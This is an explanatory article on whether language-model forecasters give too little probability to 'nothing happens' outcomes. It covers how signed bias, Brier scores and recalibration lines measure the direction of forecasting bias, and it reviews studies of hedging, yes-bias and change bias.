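# Do language model forecasters underpredict "nothing happens"?

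## What it means to forecast that nothing happens

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of a war, a bankruptcy or a successful drug trial. Often nothing happens, meaning that the war does not start, the company stays in business, or the drug does no better than a placebo. Researchers disagree about whether the models assign that outcome a high enough probability.

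FutureSearch, which works on AI forecasters, describes one such question in *Agents sometimes catastrophize*. It asked an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuelan territory between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The null outcome, in which nothing happens, was eleven weeks without a confirmed strike. The agent gave a strike a 15% chance, leaving 85% for the null outcome. The question resolved "yes" because on 24 December the CIA hit an empty Venezuelan dock with a drone, though nobody was hurt.

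A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events given a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, and this may have been one of those times. To find out whether a forecaster gives the null outcome too little or too much probability, we need many questions and an agreed definition of "nothing happens".

### How a model arrives at a number

A language model generates text by repeatedly adding to what came before, and it produces a forecast in the same way. Given a question, it writes some reasoning and then a probability. In the simplest set-up, the model uses only what it learned in training. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, and recorded the models' probabilities.

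Other set-ups add search and repeated forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI systems and people. Its own baseline bots have access to current news and combine five separate forecasts into each number they submit, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The same model with the same prompt may return 12% on one run and 20% on the next. Taking an average or median reduces this variation but cannot remove a bias that all the runs share. Outside competitors go further. The winners of the autumn 2025 contest made about 28 model calls per question, usually spread over research, forecasting, criticism and aggregation.

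The prompt also affects the forecast. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, published a prompt that requires the model to write down the status quo outcome before it gives a probability. This is the outcome if the state of affairs at the time of the forecast continues to the closing date. The prompt also includes the statement that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly. A finding about a bare model may therefore not hold for the same model with a search engine and a careful prompt.

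### Three kinds of null outcome

The null outcome is usually that an event does not occur. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. One question was whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 avian influenza in the United States before 1 January 2026. Any lower total is the null outcome. Because the question writer set the threshold at 10,000, 9,000 cases would count as nothing happening, even though that many would be alarming.

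"Nothing happens" can also mean that a quantity stays the same. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, written by a volunteer in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research tournament, describes a 2012 question about how the UN's food price index would move during September. Forecasters divided their probability among a large rise, a small rise, a small fall, a large fall and "no change", which meant that the index would stay the same after rounding to a whole number. Almost every number moves if measured finely enough, so someone has to decide how small a movement counts as none. Many questions have no such threshold. For example, one ForecastBench question was whether a Federal Reserve estimate of 30-year expected inflation would be higher a year later. The answer is "no" whether the estimate falls or stays the same, so a confident "no" doesn't show that the forecaster expects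 no change.

Finally, an experiment can show no effect. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 two versions of a question about opioid drugs in mice. In one, a study would show by December 2025 that compounds with a particular action at the opioid receptor strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without adding to the effects on breathing and the heart. In the other, such compounds would not increase pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, and both answers were wrong. The example mixes uncertainty about whether the compounds work with uncertainty about whether anyone demonstrates it by the deadline. GPT-5.4's written reasoning for its first answer cited the low odds of "this exact finding appearing" in time, which is an argument about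 whether an event would happen rather than whether the compounds work.

Evidence about one kind of null outcome does not necessarily apply to another, because different things make each kind likely. Whether an event fails to happen depends mainly on how rare it is and how long the forecast window is. Whether a quantity stays the same depends mainly on how much it usually varies and how wide a band counts as "no change". An experiment comes out null when the treatment does little, or when the study is too small to detect its effect. Journals also favour positive results, so published papers, and therefore a model's training text, underrepresent null results.

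*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that smaller models assumed too much persistence when they had to continue a number series. Their forecasts stayed too close to the latest value, while the series tended to drift back towards its average. Large models assumed close to the right amount of persistence, at least over short horizons. The smaller models therefore erred towards predicting no change, but this doesn't show how they would answer a question about a coup.

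### "No", low numbers and preferences

The null outcome is sometimes "yes". If the question is "Will the minister stay in office until June?", "no" means the minister left. ForecastBench contains questions of this form, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October 2025. A researcher who counts every "no" as a forecast of the status quo will misclassify these questions.

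When a quantity is trending, forecasters can disagree about what counts as the status quo. In its second season, the Good Judgment Project asked whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before 1 April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Passing 250,000 was a change if the status quo meant the current count, but if it meant the current rate of increase, only a sudden end to the exodus could keep the count below 250,000. One volunteer forecaster took the second view and thought the forecast should be at least 99%, while several teammates forecast 75%. The count passed 250,000 six months before the deadline.

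A low probability isn't always a forecast of the status quo either. On the minister question, "yes" means no change, so 10% is a strong forecast of change. Even where "yes" means change, a low probability can be much too high. Suppose that coups happen in a certain type of country once in 200 years. A model that puts 8% on a coup this year seems fairly sure that nothing will happen, but 8% is sixteen times the base rate of 0.5%.

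Preferring the status quo is also different from predicting that it will continue. Economists and psychologists use "status quo bias" for people's habit of sticking with the option they already have, such as the default pension plan. A model that advises a firm to keep its present supplier is recommending the status quo, not forecasting that the supplier will still be in business next year. The Good Judgment volunteer, however, uses the same term for a forecasting technique. Having "a conscious status quo bias" in this sense means starting from the assumption that things will stay as they are, then looking for evidence that positively favours a change.

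### Resolution, base rates and scores

A forecast becomes right or wrong at resolution, when the question is officially settled, for example as "yes" or "no". The question writer fixes the criteria for this in advance. Each question in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes the exact event, the source of the measurement and the resolution date. Such details can decide the outcome, as when a strike on an empty dock was enough for a "yes" on Venezuela because any confirmed drone strike or airstrike counted, however small.

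The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of similar cases. For the food price question, the Good Judgment volunteer looked back over roughly a year of monthly figures. The index had moved by 3% or more in four of those months, so the base rate for a smaller movement was about two-thirds. It had not changed in one month, so the base rate for "no change" was about one-twelfth. The volunteer then made a modest shift towards a rise because of reports of a drought in the United States. The final forecast gave 10% to "no change" and 35% to a small rise, which is what happened. The agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) has a similar instruction to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

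Choosing the class takes judgement, and sometimes no class is obvious. The volunteer could not easily find one for the question whether a government force would take the Somali town of Kismayo before November 2012, and offers that question as a counterexample to the rule of favouring the status quo.

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it rates 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score for a single question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). Scores are averaged across questions, and lower is better. The agent's 15% forecast on Venezuela scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225. Without a strike, it would have scored 0.0225.

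Take ten questions, of which three resolve "yes", and three forecasters who each repeat one number:

| Forecast on every question | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (3 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 30% | (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 10% | (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 | 0.25 |

The forecaster at 50% gives the events far too much probability and the one at 10% gives them far too little, but their Brier scores are identical. The Brier score measures the size of the errors but does not measure their direction, which is what is in dispute here.

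The forecaster who always answers 30% has the best score despite knowing nothing about any individual question. Li and colleagues use a similar constant forecast as their baseline, set in hindsight to the actual share of "yes" outcomes. On the most recent questions, this baseline scored about 0.216, and four Claude models working from memory scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Without the baseline, the models' scores might look like a large improvement on the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

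### Why most event questions resolve "no"

Most questions on the large platforms resolve "no". Polymarket's own accuracy page puts the "yes" share at 26.7% of all resolved markets, as reported in Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed have resolved "no". In Metaculus's bot contests, the "no" share was 80% in the second quarter of 2025, by its own count, and 67% in spring 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

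Part of the explanation is how people write such questions. A question resolves "yes" only if the named event happens in the stated form and before the deadline. Otherwise it resolves "no". A typical question from the spring 2026 contest, as Metaculus describes it, was whether OpenAI would file the first registration papers for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A filing on 16 March would have meant "no". Short windows also make "no" more likely. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, independently of the other months, its chance over three months is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Over a year it is 46%. An event can therefore be nearly certain to happen eventually, even though each quarterly question about it will probably resolve "no".

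Question writers also choose events that are in the news, and these need only be conceivable, not likely. The Good Judgment volunteer noticed that many of the tournament's questions were about possibilities that were prominent in the media, which tempted forecasters to predict change. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. Her party was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements that a candidate needs, but it reported such trouble regularly, and only in 1981 had this prevented its candidate from running.

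Questions don't always resolve "no" more often than "yes". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michal Dubrawski quotes a rough count by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, in which 54% of the platform's yes-or-no questions resolved "yes" between 1 March and 10 July of one year, against a historical average of about 30%. The balance also depends on how the questions are written. Some researchers write them after the fact from news reports. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tilts the sample towards events that occurred, because newspapers rarely report it when something unsurprisingly doesn't happen. The paper's example is a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

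"No" is underrated only if it happens more often than its price implies, however many questions resolve "no". The artist Sterling Crispin built a Polymarket bot that only buys "no", and Protos reports that it loses money. A "no" contract pays a dollar if the event doesn't occur, so a buyer who pays 80 cents and is right 73% of the time loses an average of seven cents per contract. Similarly, a model underpredicts "no" only if the probabilities it gives "no" are lower than the frequency with which "no" happens. This can result from hedging (pulling every probability towards 50%), yes-bias (favouring whichever outcome the question names) or change bias (favouring departures from the status quo, however the question is worded).

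### The competing answers

One answer is that language models assign too much probability to events happening. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found that the average forecast of their twelve models was significantly above 50%, although the questions split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". They call this an acquiescence effect. On this view, a model tends to favor the event the question describes, leaving too little probability for the null outcome.

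The other answer is that the direction of the bias varies with the model, the subject and the wording, or even favours "no". Wu and colleagues report persistent response biases in the six models they tested. On average, all six dated scientific advances later than they appeared. FutureSearch reports that Opus 4.6 agents tend to consider the most extreme version of an event, correctly explain why it is unlikely, and then give that low probability to the whole event, including mild versions such as a drone strike on an empty dock.

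## How the bias is measured and how a measurement can mislead

The simplest measure of whether a model expects too much or too little change is signed bias, the average probability the model gave to change minus the share of cases in which change occurred. It is positive when the model expects too much change and negative when it expects too little. If a model gives change an average probability of 38% over 200 questions, and 60 of them (30%) end in change, its signed bias is +8 percentage points. Medical statisticians make the same comparison when they test a tool that predicts disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it "calibration-in-the-large" and treat it as the least demanding of four levels of calibration.

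Luck also affects this number. If each of the 200 changes had a 30% chance, the observed share would typically differ from 30% by about three points. Luck could then easily explain a bias of +3, but would be unlikely to explain one of +8. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which they rarely are. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, whose result affected many questions about 2025. Luck can therefore shift the results of a few hundred questions about one season in the same direction.

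### Why the common scores hide the direction

Most evaluations of AI forecasters report the Brier score, which squares each error and so doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. If an event's true chance is t and the forecast is p, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it.

Squaring also means that errors about unlikely events barely change the score. For an event with a true chance of 5%, the correct forecast scores 0.0475 on average, and a forecast of 10%, twice the true chance, scores only 0.0025 worse. Paleka and colleagues consider a benchmark that is half rare events and half coin-flips. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips averages about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-flips averages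 about 0.1 and ranks higher. A model could therefore rise in such a ranking while badly overestimating the chance of unlikely changes.

Expected calibration error is the other common measure. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, such as all those between 20% and 30%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The error is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin (Guthrie and Franck, 2023, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*). Taking the absolute value again discards the direction of each gap. A model with an error of 5 could be too optimistic throughout, too pessimistic throughout, or neither (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026, *OptimismBench*).

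The problem affects recent work too. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on resolved news questions in five runs, each with a different scoring rule as the reward. On 965 new questions, the original model had a calibration error of 11.0 points, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had 4.3. Neither number shows whether the original model expected too many events or too few. They also split each model's error into bias, information and noise. The bias term has a sign, but they compare the models by its absolute size. Their charts give a better clue to direction, because the trained models give low probabilities much more often than the original did. Since only 28.5% of the questions resolved "yes", the original's forecasts were probably too high on average.

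Measures of ranking don't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. The most common, the AUC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that did not. Adding the same amount to every forecast leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British tools for predicting heart disease, which other researchers tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the tool with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other tool, which was well calibrated.

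### The recalibration line

Signed bias keeps the direction but cannot reveal the cause. A model that hedges will raise its forecasts wherever change is unlikely. It will then have a positive signed bias even though it has no leaning towards change. A recalibration line separates the two:

logit(q) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the forecast probability of change, and q is how often change occurred when the model gave that forecast. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, negative below 50% and positive above. The evaluator first codes every question so that "yes" means change, which requires reversing both the forecast and the outcome for a question like "Will the minister stay in office?"

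A calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. At a forecast of 50% the term with b disappears, so a depends only on how often change happens at that forecast. If a is −0.4, change happens about 40% of the time, and the model overpredicts it. If a is positive, the model underpredicts change. A slope b above 1 means the model hedges, with forecasts too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means its forecasts are too extreme. Clinical researchers fit the same line to disease predictions, as in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease whose risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

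Some evaluators fix b at 1 and estimate only a. The intercept then reflects the average error, as signed bias does, so it again includes the effect of hedging. Even when both a and b are estimated, separating hedging from a tilt towards change requires forecasts on both sides of 50%. If a model answers 40% to everything and 30% of the changes happen, a = 0 with b = 2.1 (pure hedging) fits perfectly, and so does a = −0.44 with b = 1 (pure tilt towards change).

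### Separating hedging, yes-bias and change bias

A constructed example shows something else the line misses. In it, the true chance of change is 30% in some cases and 70% in others. Each model is asked "Will it change?" about each case and, separately, "Will it stay the same?" Subtracting the answer to the second question from 100% gives the implied chance of change. The table gives that implied chance for four models.

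| Model | "Will it change?" True chance 30% | "Will it change?" True chance 70% | "Will it stay?" True chance 30% | "Will it stay?" True chance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Hedging: moves halfway to 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Yes-bias of 10 points | 40% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Change bias of 10 points | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

In the yes-bias row, the model adds ten percentage points to the probability of whatever outcome the question names. If the true chance of change is 30%, the chance of staying the same is 70%, so the model answers 80% to "Will it stay?", which leaves 20% for change.

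All three biased models give 40% in the first column, so a test that asks only about unlikely changes, and always names the change, can't distinguish them. Adding cases where change is likely reveals hedging, because the hedging model's forecasts are too low there and the others' are too high. Reversing the wording reveals yes-bias, because the yes-biased model's error then changes sign. Only a model with a true change bias gives change too much probability in all four columns. On the recalibration line, hedging gives a = 0 and b of about 2.1. Yes-bias and change bias both give a of about −0.46 under the first wording, but under the reversed wording the yes-biased model's a becomes +0.46.

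The two biases need different corrections. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes a formula that averages the log odds of several forecasts and multiplies the average by a constant. This pushes the forecast away from 50%, and it improved the system's Brier score. With a constant of 2.1, the formula would correct the hedging model's 40% to 30% and its 60% to 70%. It would also correct the change-biased model's 40% to 30%, but it would raise that model's 80% to 95%, when the truth is 70%.

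Checking whether a model's two answers add up to 100% detects only one of the biases in the table, yes-bias. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran this check on several models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They counted a failure when a pair of answers was at least as incoherent as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini failed 58% of the time. But a model can pass the check and still be biased. The paper notes that a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass. The change-biased model in the table would also pass, because its answers of 40% for "change" and 60% for "stay" add up to 100%.

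*OptimismBench* has the same limitation, despite its name. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes, such as passing an exam and not passing it. Their measure, Skew, is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that always gave 80% to success and 20% to failure would score zero, however unrealistic the 80% was. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because its answers averaged about 57% for the good outcomes and 56% for the bad ones, a yes-bias that the paper describes as inflation of both. Since the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, they can't show whether a model is too optimistic or expects too much change. To test that, an evaluator needs to ask both wordings of questions that have real resolutions. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) is an early example of reversing real forecasting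 questions, which it tested on Google's PaLM 2.

Even with reversed wordings, the comparison can mislead. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Another version asked whether the clause was valid, and a third asked whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whichever side that answer supports.

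The published counts suggest a different conclusion from Braun's. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first option, "valid", for 63% of the English items. Its answers implied "valid" for only 37% under the plain yes-or-no wording and 43% under the "disagree" wording, where "no" means valid. Both wordings moved it away from the option that the question named, and the other four models moved the same way. Braun's conclusion depends on comparing the "no" answers under the "disagree" wording with the neutral count for "void", when the matching count is the one for "valid". On a like-for-like comparison, the models had the opposite of a yes-bias. These were classification tasks rather than forecasts, so they are more useful for showing how to check for yes-bias than for showing whether forecasters have it.

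The direction of the bias may also differ between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no" on logic questions. It calculates a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and uses the lower figure as a baseline. The average of the two could look respectable even if the model got nearly all of one kind right and nearly all of the other wrong. Averaging signed bias across models can also hide opposite biases.

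### Sorting by forecast or by outcome

A model's average forecast on the questions where nothing happened does not by itself show that it expects too much change, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can seem to overpredict change on those questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of change to 100 questions and a 60% chance to another 100, and change occurs in exactly 20 of the first set and 60 of the second. Its average forecast of change is 33% on the 120 questions where nothing happened, which looks too high, and 50% on the 80 where change occurred, which looks too low, even though both probabilities matched how often change occurred.

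This happens because nobody knew the outcome when making the forecast. Sorting by outcome puts all the likely changes that failed to happen in the null group and all the unlikely changes that did happen in the change group. Sorting by forecast avoids this. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts with similar values and averaging the outcomes in each group. In this example, the averages are 20% and 60%, exactly as forecast.

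The effect can be large when forecasting quantities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an outcome in which one third of the variance was predictable and two thirds was noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. For any given outcome, this ideal forecast was on average only a third as far from zero as the outcome, so it seemed to underestimate every large movement. A second forecaster always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second forecaster's was 6.96. Among the 5% or so of cases with the highest outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

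People judge real forecasters this way after disasters. Lerch and colleagues recall the Italian seismologists who went on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, and they were finally acquitted in 2015. A list of events that AI forecasters failed to predict is flawed evidence for the same reason. It can show how a model reasons, but it will make any honest forecaster look too confident that nothing would happen.

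### Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of sorting can matter. The researchers tested whether models can predict how much an idea will change the result of a training run. They used eight past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, with tasks such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, and started each task from a middling solution. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that solution, then two further changes to each modified version, and implemented them all. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results.

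Five models then predicted the new score for every idea: the three that had proposed the ideas, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. Each model saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. The prompt included a warning that changes sometimes help, sometimes hurt and sometimes do nothing. To make changes in score comparable across tasks, the researchers divided each one by the standard deviation, σ, of the actual changes on that task. They counted improvements as positive.

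The models usually predicted the direction of an idea's effect correctly. Opus 5.5 was right for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3, the weakest model, was right for 69%. Accuracy varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's predictions shared 94% of their variance with the results on classifying toxic comments, but only 39% on dog breeds. In one dog-breed case, GPT-6 Astra proposed stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, and predicted that it would do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

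Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate the size of changes, based on a line fitted to predicted changes as a function of actual changes. For Opus 5.5 the slope is 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2σ goes with a predicted improvement of about 1.2σ. But this method sorts the cases by outcome. As in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, even a calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, because no forecaster can foresee everything that contributes to a large change.

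To find out whether the predicted changes were too small, we need the reverse regression, of actual change on predicted change. It shows how much the score changed on average for a given prediction, and its slope is 1 for a calibrated forecaster. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to R², the share of variance that predictions and results have in common, so dividing R² by the published slope gives the slope of the reverse regression.

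| Model | Slope of predicted on actual change | R² | Slope of actual on predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures and is not a finding of Bansal and colleagues. It reverses the apparent direction of the error. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1σ, the average improvement was about 0.8σ. Measured this way, all five models predicted somewhat too much change, and Opus 5.5 was the closest to calibrated.

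The second line, of actual on predicted change, is the safer guide because the results are noisy. The researchers ran each idea only once, so part of every measured change may be due to chance. This noise flattens the line of predicted on actual change but, on average, doesn't alter the slope of actual on predicted change. The noise was probably modest, since 58 of the 66 pairs of results came within 0.25σ of each other when two different models implemented the same ideas.

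The set of ideas limits the conclusion more seriously. To include both gains and losses, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, in ways that a competent engineer might still propose in good faith. A normal research project would have a different mix, which could change both slopes. The predictions were also point forecasts, single numbers without probabilities, so they show the size of the predicted change but not the predicted probability that an idea would have no effect.

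### The no-change baseline

A model's forecasts can have little bias and still be useless. Forecasters use the no-change baseline, which always predicts that the present state will continue, as a minimum standard. In the machine-learning study, this baseline predicts that every idea will leave the score unchanged. If the regression line of predicted on actual change has slope s and passes through zero, as it nearly does for all five models, then a model's squared error is about 1 − 2s + s²/R² times the baseline's. This comes to 54% for Opus 5.5 and 92% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's predictions were only slightly better than the baseline's.

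A model could lose to the no-change rule without having a change bias, because it could predict changes of the right size but in the wrong direction. The rule can also be a poor forecast. In a series that drifts back to its average, the best forecast after an unusually high value is a fall. *Behavioral Economics of AI* measures the bias with simulated series in which a coefficient, ρ, sets how much of the current distance from the average carries over to the next period. With ρ = 1, the best forecast is no change. With ρ = 0.5, the best forecast after a value 10 points above average is 5 points above average. The researchers showed each model a chart of 40 past values, asked for the next ones, and calculated the ρ its forecasts implied. Comparing that with the true ρ shows whether the model expects too much or too little persistence, which a comparison with the no-change rule alone would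 not show.

For yes-or-no events, the no-change rule gives every change a probability of zero. On the questions that Turtel and colleagues used, treating every "yes" as a change, the rule would be right 71.5% of the time. But its Brier score would be 0.285, far worse than the 0.204 from forecasting 28.5% for every question. The rule can therefore be easy to beat on the Brier score but hard to beat on the share of correct answers. Its signed bias is −28.5 points, the most negative possible on those questions.

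### How the choice of questions changes the result

The same forecaster can have a positive, zero or negative signed bias depending on the set of questions. For example, the hedging model that moves every probability halfway to 50% has a signed bias of about +11 points on a set where 28.5% of the cases end in change, zero on an evenly split set, and −10 points where 70% end in change. A positive signed bias on a typical set of mostly "no" questions is therefore weak evidence of change bias. A positive signed bias on an evenly split set, like the one Schoenegger and colleagues used, is stronger evidence because hedging can't explain it, although yes-bias still can.

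The way researchers collect questions can also raise or lower the share in which something changes. News-based questions tilt towards "yes", so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a language model swap key names and details to produce similar questions with less predictable answers. Using only questions that have already resolved also distorts the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a test set of questions resolved by January 2024. That question could be in the set only if the answer was "yes", because otherwise it would still have been open. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early. Such questions make change look more common than it was, so a calibrated model appears to underpredict it.

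Some gaps in the questions have the opposite effect. The same paper imagines a company that closes early in 2025. A year earlier, a forecaster might well have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But a researcher who later writes questions from news reports will find few articles about a company that no longer exists. The sample therefore omits the closure, and models that expected business as usual aren't penalized for missing it.

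Finally, a benchmark's overall figure may mostly reflect one subject. In a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates about whether violence would increase in a given place and period. Those questions would carry half the weight in any signed bias calculated over the whole set. A model that overpredicted fighting and underpredicted movement in share prices could have an overall bias close to zero.

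## The case that models expect too much to happen

When a question is about an unlikely event, hedging, yes-bias and change bias all push the forecast too high, and the error misleads anyone who acts on the forecast just as much whatever its cause. People who think models expect too much to happen can therefore cite quite different results, including some that provide little evidence of change bias specifically.

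Those who think models expect too much to happen can also point to experiments in which models stand in for the participants in a psychology study. The models often show effects that the real participants didn't. This evidence supports the same conclusion as the earlier evidence, but it measures something different.

### Twelve models and 31 questions

The best-known evidence about events comes from late 2023, when Schoenegger and colleagues put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so the results are historical. The questions ranged from the war in Gaza to the Booker Prize. The researchers asked each question within 48 hours of its opening, before anyone knew the answer, so no model could have memorised it. They asked each model to answer each question three times, using a prompt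 that told it to consider base rates and similar past events.

Some models refused certain questions and others had technical faults, which left 1,007 forecasts. Their mean was 57.35% and their median 60%, but 14 of the 31 questions, or 45%, resolved "yes". The mean forecast was about 12 points too high. Hedging would move forecasts towards 50%, not past it, so this suggests a leaning towards "yes".

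The size of the leaning is much less certain than the published statistics suggest. The paper gives a t statistic of 86.2 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%, but you get that value by comparing the average, 57.35, with 0.5 instead of 50. The published average and standard deviation give a t of about 11, which would still be very strong evidence of a leaning if the 1,007 forecasts were independent. But they are repeated answers to only 31 questions, several of them about the same war.

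With so few questions, luck also matters. If the models were right and the events had an average chance of 57%, fourteen or fewer of the 31 would still happen roughly one time in eight, even if the questions were unrelated. The models clearly favoured "yes" in the sense of answering above 50%. They probably favoured it too much, but 31 questions are too few to establish that firmly.

The study also cannot separate yes-bias from change bias, because Schoenegger and colleagues asked each question in only one wording. For most of the questions, "yes" meant that something would happen, such as Hamas losing control of Gaza or Bitcoin reaching $40,000. For a few, "yes" meant that things would stay as they were, such as Mike Johnson remaining Speaker of the US House of Representatives until 2024, the Conservatives holding their seat in the Mid Bedfordshire by-election, or George Weah winning re-election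 as president of Liberia. On these questions, yes-bias favours the status quo and change bias works against it, so an average over all 31 questions mixes the two.

The models' tendency to overpredict events hurt their accuracy surprisingly little. The median of all the models' forecasts on each question had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median forecast of the human crowd, a difference well within chance. An average error of 12 percentage points adds only 0.12², or about 0.015, to a Brier score. The median forecast still overpredicted events because most of the models did.

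### Few forecasts near zero

Averages can hide how models forecast the least likely events, and a second study from the same period is more informative about these. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for news about a question, summarised the most relevant articles and asked two versions of GPT-4 for three forecasts each. The system combined the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that gives less weight to outliers. On 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd.

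Much of the gap came from questions on which the crowd was nearly certain. Where the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's Brier score was worse by 0.04, because the system rarely gave such confident forecasts itself, for example probabilities below 5%. Where the crowd gave between 30% and 70%, the system did better on the questions used for this analysis, with a Brier score of 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246.

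A difference of 0.04 implies large errors at this end of the scale. If the crowd's probabilities were right, this difference is the average squared distance between the system's forecasts and the crowd's. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the system's forecasts were typically about 20 percentage points away from crowd forecasts of around 3% or 97%. For an event with a 3% chance, that would mean a forecast of about 23%.

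The problem gets worse as a question's deadline approaches. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening over ten weeks and is equally likely to occur at any point. If nine weeks pass without it, the chance for the final week is only 1 − 0.8^0.1, or about 2%. A good forecaster should therefore lower the probability over time, even if there is no news. Halawi and colleagues found that the crowd's scores improved faster than the system's as questions neared their end. They suggest that the system kept hedging as the evidence became more decisive, and suspect that safety training had made its forecasts cautious.

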